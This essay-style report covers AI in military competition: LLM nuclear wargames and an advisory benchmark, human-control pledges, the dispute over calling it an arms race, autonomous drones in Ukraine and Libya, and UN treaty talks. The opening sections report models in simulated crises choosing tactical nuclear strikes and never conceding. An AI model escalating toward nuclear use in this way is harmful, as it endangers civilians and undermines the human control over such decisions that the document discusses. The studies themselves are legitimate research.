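In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Tactical use here means limited strikes rather than attacks on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games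 in which it reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model made even a minimal concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledged that the games with time limits also had different scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

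The game's rules also explain part of the escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. A rule for accidents replaced some nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones, never milder ones. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counted 46 such accidents and pointed out that they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both wars, the accident escalated GPT-5.2's action, so the 14% in the table does not reflect a decision by that model to start an all-out war. Payne reported this but also wrote that GPT-5.2 had "proved willing" to go that far.

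The 95% figure is also less surprising than it looks. By the forum post's count, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions. Games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, raised the more basic objection that games between language models provide data on language models but reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They found the escalation unsurprising because developers train the models on texts that mostly discuss threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Most of the private discussions in which officials doubt their own threats never reach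 the training data.

A simulated leader is also very different from a command system, in which officers check warnings, advisers argue and a head of government decides. Payne acknowledged in King's College London's *Shall we play a game* that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." He was more concerned about AI that selects targets or assesses how far a crisis has escalated. Rivera and colleagues worried that officials who rely on an AI adviser might carry out its proposals with little thought, in effect letting it decide. Neither experiment included officials, so neither could measure whether they would defer to AI in this way. The experiments also did not test machine speed, because all sides' actions in a turn took effect together, so a model gained nothing by choosing faster.

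In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models in a role closer to that of an adviser. They work at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision software. They asked eight models to recommend one of several options in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues cautioned that such differences might reflect real strategy rather than bias.

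All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An officer who asked such a model twice about the same crisis might therefore get opposite advice. Even low rates of nuclear recommendations could add up over a crisis. The highest rate for any model was 1.9%, which would give about a 45% chance of at least one recommendation to use nuclear weapons over 31 independent decisions. But real decisions depend on each other, and people could reject the advice.

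### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was much of what the American commission had wanted from China in 2021, but it was a political statement with no inspections and no definition of control. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some such commitment, including Russia, India and Pakistan but not North Korea or Israel.

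The 2022 wording is broader because it also covers the information on which a leader decides, which matters when a warning system is wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. Under the Lima wording, a president could still decide in a few minutes based on a warning that no person had questioned.

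Neither the 2022 promise nor the Lima statement stops a government from using software to search for the other side's missiles, the danger Geist and Lohn described.

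## 2017–2026: the dispute over calling it an arms race

In November 2017, eleven weeks after President Putin told students that the leader in AI would rule the world, two researchers at Cambridge University finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a five-page paper on the harm that such talk could do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) noted that companies' research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and that states such as China had announced ambitious goals, but they treated the story of a race as a risk separate from the race itself. At a conference in February 2018, the paper shared a best-paper award sponsored by the Partnership on AI, which large American AI companies had founded.

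### How talk could start a race

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because a government that thinks it is behind may come to see safety rules and joint research as helping its rival. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that in a real race, competitors have an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict may rise. The winner might also hold power over everybody else, a danger OpenAI's founders were arguing about that same autumn. These fears are independent, so someone who is sure that nobody will gain a decisive lead still has reason to worry about untested systems.

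Talk of an arms race can also start one. Suppose officials in country A hear a false report that country B is racing to build superhuman AI, when B is only subsidising software for its factories. A raises its research budget and stops selling B its best chips. B's leaders had given superhuman AI little thought, but now they wonder why A is so anxious about it, and they start a programme in case A is right. A's spies find the programme, and the officials who believed the report conclude that it was accurate. The race here starts from a false report alone, whereas in the earlier drone example A had a real fear of raids on its border.

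The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Paul Scharre, who popularised the idea of a flash war, had argued more narrowly in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe AI, not that the country would fall behind.

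Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered how researchers could respond, and briefly explored other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Later writers suggested areas for collaboration. According to *Competition or Cooperation*, a newsletter's summary of one of their essays, the United States and China would both benefit from AI for climate change, global health and disaster response.

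Replacing the term "arms race" may not change much by itself. In the 2013 model of a race between developers, the danger depends on enmity, which is how bad each team thinks it would be if a rival won. Gentler wording helps if it reduces enmity, but an official who expects the winner to rule the world will probably keep racing whatever people call it.

### A technology, not a weapon

Political scientist Heather Roff wrote that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre quotes her in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and gives the usual reason, which is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Hatz found that scholars tend to agree, and cites Matthijs Maas, who made the argument in 2019.

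This objection corrects the word without lowering the stakes, as Scharre's own historical account shows. The steam engine wasn't a weapon either, but countries that were slow to industrialise often ended up ruled by countries that industrialised faster. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by only 7%. Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 62% in 1900, while China's share fell from roughly a third to 6%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

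Comparing AI to industrial technology does change the advice. Countries grew rich from industrial technology by using it widely over decades, so a government that sees AI in this way should worry more about whether its hospitals, factories and army can use it well than about which country currently has the best model. Scharre has since called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", according to Rodriguez.

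*AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, dismisses the phrase "arms race" as intellectual laziness and objects that "AI is not an arm". It adds that people usually declare an arms race to get more money spent, to criticise whoever is in office or to win support for reducing a risk. The last motive fits the signatories of the 2015 open letter, but the objection that AI is not a weapon hardly applies to them, because they were writing about autonomous weapons. It applies better to the politicians who used their phrase for AI in general.

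By 2023 the criticism was common enough that Chatham House (2023), a London institute for international affairs, included the idea of an AI race in its list of dominant assumptions that policymakers should question.

### Gains for both sides

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding objected in 2018 to the zero-sum assumption that whatever China gains from AI, the United States must lose. Alex Pascal and Tim Hwang took up a similar theme in Foreign Policy (2019) after the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a televised debate that America was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China right now". Yang cited China's access to data and its investment in research, neither of which is a loss for Americans in the way that a new Chinese missile might be.

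AI companies have repeatedly built on their rivals' research, including between the United States and China. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model shocked American investors in 2025, built some smaller versions of that model on Llama, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released for others to use. Arbel and Tokson recount that Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built its model.

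Trade also still ties the countries together. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) noted that the world economy had "barely deglobalised at all" despite protectionist talk, and that some components for digital networks are so specialised that only a few manufacturers make them.

Trade in chips benefits both countries, but it also lets one cut off another that depends on it. The objection that the term "arms race" wrongly treats AI as zero-sum is strong against politicians who talk as if every Chinese start-up were a defeat, but it does little to answer generals who worry about the military balance.

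### The spending test

Scharre's most distinctive argument was about military spending. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between them rather than domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10% and may reach 20% or 25%.

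Scharre cited Bloomberg Government's estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. That was about 0.7% of a budget of over $700 billion, so he concluded that there was no arms race. In Rodriguez's later interview with him, the figure is roughly 1%.

Wallace's question was about growth, and these figures show only AI's share of the budget. But a small share limits how much AI can affect the total. To raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%, AI would have had to add $35 billion in a single year, seven times the entire $5 billion.

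Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI alone rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year before inflation, well above Wallace's threshold. These requests evidently cover less than Bloomberg's estimate did, and new programmes often grow quickly because they start small. Still, the answer depends on what is measured. A critic who measures the whole defence budget will find no arms race in AI until AI makes up a large part of that budget, and a warning would be late by then.

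Scharre's figures are also getting old, which makes them poor evidence about the present, though they are still good evidence about 2020. He saw no surge in 2021, but in April 2026 Chatham House published a research paper on a surge of investment in defence technology and in technology with both civilian and military uses.

Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, but he still saw danger in it, because he feared that armies would field AI before they had tested it. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than testing. No rival army was about to field such an aircraft, so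 the Osprey shows that armies can skip tests even without a race. Fear of a rival would presumably add to the pressure.

### Does the definition fit?

A competition is an arms race only if the states are rivals, each builds up in response to the other, and the build-up is unusually fast.

The United States and China are rivals in AI weapons and have responded to each other. Robert Work cited Russian and Chinese plans when he promoted the Third Offset, and Chinese organisations translated American reports on AI. It is less clear how much of the American build-up was a response, because contractors also lobbied for it, and Wallace's definition of an arms race excluded growth with domestic causes. The programmes grew quickly, but up to 2024 they were too small to change the overall pace of military spending. The two countries were therefore in a military competition that could turn into an arms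 race, and the 2026 investment surge may mean that it has.

Russia and Ukraine have built up much faster. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study produced with Austria's defence ministry, reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies are involved in making AI-powered drones. But the two countries are already at war, and political scientists usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals at peace.

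The evidence that each side responds to the other is stronger for AI as a whole. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China responded by speeding up its efforts to make its own chips, according to an *MIT Technology Review* essay of January 2025 that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. Companies respond to each other even faster. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

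The build-up is fast in the United States, where companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, but much slower in China. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised from investors with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. Wallace required both sides to speed up at once, and most of this money is not being spent on weapons. "Technology race" is a fair name for it, as long as people remember that one side is spending far more than the other.

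### A fiction made in America

In his 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further than he and Cave had in 2018 and called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence largely an American invention. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he considers it a fiction that China is already racing for that advantage.

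Much of the evidence against calling it an arms race comes from Chinese policy. Transformer reports that AI+, China's main plan for using AI across its economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan's most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with an ageing population. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to do. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an American who finds it in a Chinese document may read more into it than the author meant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI.

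All this evidence concerns China's public behaviour, and a government with a secret programme would not put it in an economic plan. The sources are also not fully independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies partly on his work. Still, given this evidence, the burden of proof is on people who claim that China is racing to superintelligence.

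### How companies used China

American companies began using the argument in 2017. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, while testifying to the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that limits on uses such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors.

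Military contractors used the same argument to ask for money. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

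Other companies used China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China. When the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, in support of data centres, government purchases of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data.

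Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Anthropic and Nvidia both cited competition with China to support opposite policies, and each company's position suited its own interests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs the chips, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

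Money was not the only motive. Several officials who worked on the chip controls came from research organisations concerned with national security or catastrophic risks, and some of them believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others permanently. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded some of those organisations, is now called Coefficient Giving and is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. A claim can also be true when the people making it have a financial interest in it. British shipbuilders profited from fear of the German navy before 1914, although that navy did exist.

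### Race talk and regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Abiri, asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win, and leaves the argument about the metaphor to others. He thinks it would help only if a lead in AI lasts, if the rules slow companies down considerably, and if the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would have. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

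Arbel and Tokson explain why such leads are short. Once OpenAI had shown that its new kind of model worked, competitors knew what to aim for, even though OpenAI had kept its methods secret. Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American company that speeds up may therefore help its Chinese rivals speed up too. Countries have kept much longer leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

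The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If China is only 2% behind, an American official might say that the United States can't risk slowing down at all. Arbel and Tokson answer that there is no finish line, so a lead is worth little and losing it does little harm. That seems right for ordinary products, but it fails if AI becomes able to improve itself so quickly that a few months are decisive. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI does for AI developers. This disagreement is unresolved, and much of the argument about racing depends on it.

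Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation is weaker. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and a limit on exhaust fumes gives a carmaker a clearer goal than any current rule can give an AI company trying to make a model safe.

It is harder to prove that race talk has weakened regulation than that companies hoped it would. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but companies would have fought a costly law even without competition from China. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing the race, but the measure failed. Race talk may also do damage in China. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American government published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were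 arguing for safety guardrails.

### The case for a real contest

Some scholars think the critics have gone too far. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published with RAND, treats an American-Chinese race to AGI as a serious prospect. Its contributors consider traditional arms control unsuited to AGI and discuss alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Späth argues that most countries can manage without building the most advanced models, but that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post". He also finds that freely available models catch up with the leading ones within months, which suggests that neither country could keep a lead for long.

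The statements from Washington are certainly those of a country in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The evidence that China is racing is thinner but growing. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's main objective, as Amadori and colleagues note, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have similar ambitions. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording but goes further than AI+ did.

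China may also be holding back because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to put everything into ever-larger models. If that is the main reason, China's restraint is weak evidence of what its leaders want, and it could end if the laboratories get more chips. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race, but the sales may also make it easier for China to join one.

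## 2020–2026: autonomous weapons in use, and the treaty talks

While scholars disputed the term "arms race", armies began to use weapons similar to those the signatories of the 2015 open letter had wanted to ban. The signatories had predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years, cheap and widely copied, and that terrorists, assassins and warlords would get them. By late 2026 people could check these predictions, but the evidence on whether weapons acted autonomously is poor. Investigators can identify a drone from its wreckage, but they can rarely tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

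### Feasible within years

In spring 2020 the Libyan government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Libya wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The experts wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

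Some newspapers reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time. The experts had not said that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. They described how the weapons worked, not what one of them did in a particular attack, and they mentioned them in the same sentence as remotely piloted drones, so a reader can't tell which hit whom. The head of the company that makes the Kargu-2 later said it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. He had an obvious reason to say so, but nobody has publicly proved him wrong. The Libyan case is therefore good evidence that a weapon with autonomous features had reached a battlefield within five years of the letter, but it doesn't show whether anyone let the weapon choose its targets.

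Some weapons met the letter's definition long before the letter appeared. Since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into any radar station it detects, without human approval. This takes little intelligence because radars transmit signals that the drone can detect. The forecast of "years, not decades" was only interesting for harder targets, such as a truck under trees or a man with a rifle.

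In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drones had attacked Russian targets by themselves on a small scale, but no outsider confirmed this. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), activists said that autonomous weapons had been used in select instances but not rolled out widely. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the weapons were "already a reality" and spreading fast. Both accounts can be true if the numbers are small and growing. The signatories' forecast has proved much more accurate than the 20 to 30 years that experts predicted in 2012.

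### Software that recommends targets

The AI that has contributed to the most deaths so far may be software that helps people choose targets, rather than an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army used software called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong, which would be some 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

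Even if the officers were right in every detail, Lavender falls outside the 2015 definition, because one person approved each target and another dropped the bomb. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also distinguishes autonomous weapons from other military AI. It gives Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons in use, and separately mentions Gaza and American operations in Iran as places where reports have linked "military AI more broadly" to serious harm to civilians.

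The ban the letter proposed would have changed very little in Gaza, a gap Edward Geist had pointed out in 2016. The signatories did write that human control should be "meaningful", and 20 seconds of it is hard to call meaningful. But they applied the word to weapons, not to the lists that officers work from.

### Cheap and mass-produced

The prediction about price came true quickly. The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. It costs roughly $400 to $500, about as much as a rifle. Ukrainian officials put the country's drone production at about 2.2 million in 2024 and around four million in 2025, and Russia also builds them in very large numbers.

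A person flies nearly all of these drones. With some, the pilot can mark a vehicle on the screen and the drone will follow it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones the year before, roughly 0.5% of its production. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for less than 1% of that year's drones. These figures leave out other suppliers and anything military units fit themselves, so the true share is higher, and it has probably risen since. But in all these cases the pilot has picked the target, so the cheap drones that armies have mass-produced so far are not autonomous weapons by the letter's definition.

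That could change because homing makes each hit cheaper. Bondar estimated that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, an army uses nearly seven drones per hit, which at $450 each costs about $3,000. At 75%, it needs one or two, so even if the homing equipment doubled the price of a drone, a hit would cost about $1,200. A drone that already has a camera and a chip that can follow a truck may need little more than new software to search for trucks.

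The United States has been slower, despite having much more money. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months and offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. When the deadline passed in August 2025, the armed forces had received hundreds, according to press reports, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new office. Ukraine, a middling power fighting for its survival, built up mass production first, largely from Chinese civilian parts. The signatories had expected the major powers' factories to lead and everybody else to buy from them.

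### Copied by rivals

Russia and Ukraine copy each other's weapons within months. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that trail a thin glass-fibre cable, which no jammer can interrupt, and Ukraine soon made its own. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. It said the drone also searches for and selects targets itself, using a computer module from the American company Nvidia. This is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon, but both sides have many wrecks to study.

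Rival countries also copy the same weapons. Russia builds its own version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, and the United States has fielded a close imitation that costs about $35,000. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it is no more autonomous than the cruise missiles that the 2015 signatories excluded from their definition of autonomous weapons.

All this supports their claim that one power's programme sets off others. The glass-fibre cable is evidence against the stronger claim that an autonomous arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Both armies faced jamming, the kind of pressure that Kevin Warwick thought would force armies to give robots more autonomy. One of their main responses was to control drones by cable, which keeps the pilot in charge. Cables snag and limit a drone's range, so both sides are also working on autonomy, but states evidently have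 more than one way to respond to jamming.

### Armed groups, assassins and ethnic killing

As predicted, armed groups have acquired many cheap drones, but evidence that they have autonomous ones is lacking. Islamic State dropped grenades from small quadcopters over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Houthis in Yemen launch Iranian-designed long-range drones, and both sides in Sudan's civil war use drones from abroad. In the well-documented cases, a person flew the drone or chose its destination. Africanews lists Sudan among the conflicts that have raised alarm about autonomous weapons, but cites no specific case.

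The closest thing to the predicted assassination happened outside Tehran in November 2020, when Israeli agents killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. According to a *New York Times* investigation, they had mounted a machine gun on a parked pickup truck, and a marksman more than 1,000 miles away fired it over a satellite link. AI software made the shot possible at that distance by correcting for the 1.6-second delay and the truck's shaking, but a person recognised the victim and pulled the trigger.

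Nobody has documented the use of autonomous weapons to pick out members of an ethnic group, but such killing has continued without them. In 2023 Sudan's Rapid Support Forces and allied militias used mostly ordinary guns to kill thousands of people in the Darfur city of El Geneina, many of them because they were Masalit. The signatories set no date for this prediction, so it may still come true, but there is reason to doubt that a lack of technology has been holding warlords back.

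### Talks that any state can stop

The signatories' proposed ban went to the members of the UN weapons convention, the CCW. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then handed the subject to the group of governmental experts that first met in 2017.

In 2019 the states in the treaty talks adopted eleven guiding principles. They agreed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether new weapons are legal and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. They also agreed that people shouldn't describe the technology in human terms. The principles aren't legally binding and add no prohibitions to the existing law of war, so a state could accept all eleven and keep developing the weapons.

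All 128 members of the convention have to agree to a decision. Their annual meeting in November 2018 ended at 11:55 p.m. with an agreement to keep talking the next year. In *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), the campaign complained that the next year's talks would be shorter and had no clear objective. A majority hoped that the convention's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would take steps towards a treaty, but it did not. In a press release that UNA-UK published as *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, the campaign blamed a minority that included the United States and Russia. American diplomats had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

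States can also use the rules to waste time. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says some have refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers or insisted on meeting only informally. It also says that finding a country willing to chair the next review conference seemed hard.

Even so, this arrangement brings in the countries with the most advanced weapons, because nobody can outvote them, and a treaty they accepted would be worth more than one they ignored. Russia's delegate made roughly this argument in 2023, when he called the expert group the sole ideal forum because it had brought in the key states. But the talks can produce a treaty only if those states eventually want one.

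### Votes in New York

In 2023 Austria and other supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. Its resolutions aren't binding, but governments have to show publicly where they stand. Member states vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then again in the full Assembly. The table gives the votes for and against, and the abstentions.

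| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Still to come in late November | Against | Against | Abstained |

The language of the 2015 letter had by then reached the UN General Assembly. In the 2023 resolution, states expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that India cast the only vote against keeping the paragraph stating these concerns. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records the final vote, and Arab News's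 *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) lists the four opponents as Russia, India, Belarus and Mali.

States requested little in the first resolutions, and support barely changed when the text became more demanding. In 2023 they requested a report from the Secretary-General. In 2024 they arranged talks in New York that were open to every state, as the campaign explained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and 96 states attended the following May. The 2025 text provided for no further talks and only asked the CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", which the campaign called extremely disappointing in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The First Committee did not urge states to negotiate rules until 29 October 2026, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío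 de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

The abstentions in 2024 seem to reflect a security dilemma. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the 15 countries that abstained. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the other five are close to Russia, so they presumably didn't want to limit a weapon that might help a smaller army hold off a larger one. Of these six, only Poland abstained again a year later.

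### What the four powers want

The American vote changed between 2024 and 2025, but American policy changed less. In 2023 the Biden administration's delegate voted for the resolution while rejecting any process outside the CCW, and both administrations have preferred non-binding rules. In October 2026 Washington proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reported. The Trump administration's stated reasons are broader, however. When the United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI in November 2025, having supported a similar one the year before, its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects this opposition with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The race for national leadership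 thus became an argument against arms control, although autonomous weapons are a small part of that race.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of a treaty. In 2023 its delegate said that Russia opposed any binding instrument or moratorium and that existing law was enough. The delegate also said autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than a human operator and help fight terrorists. Before the 2026 review conference, Russia fought over procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there.

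China abstains every year. It says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri described this position to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity. It commits China to even less than its narrow offer of 2018, because China can decide for itself when conditions have matured.

India's votes have shifted the most. It voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists it among neither the opponents nor the abstainers in the final vote of 2025. But according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), in September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work for a treaty, still named India as a key opponent of negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel. A country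 can easily let a resolution pass in New York and still resist a negotiating mandate in Geneva, where its objection counts.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had promised something very similar in 2022. The demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and they may have objected to that link with disarmament.

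### Summits and a declaration

Governments that disliked the idea of a treaty could support a milder alternative. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible AI in the military, known as REAIM, in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to use military AI responsibly.

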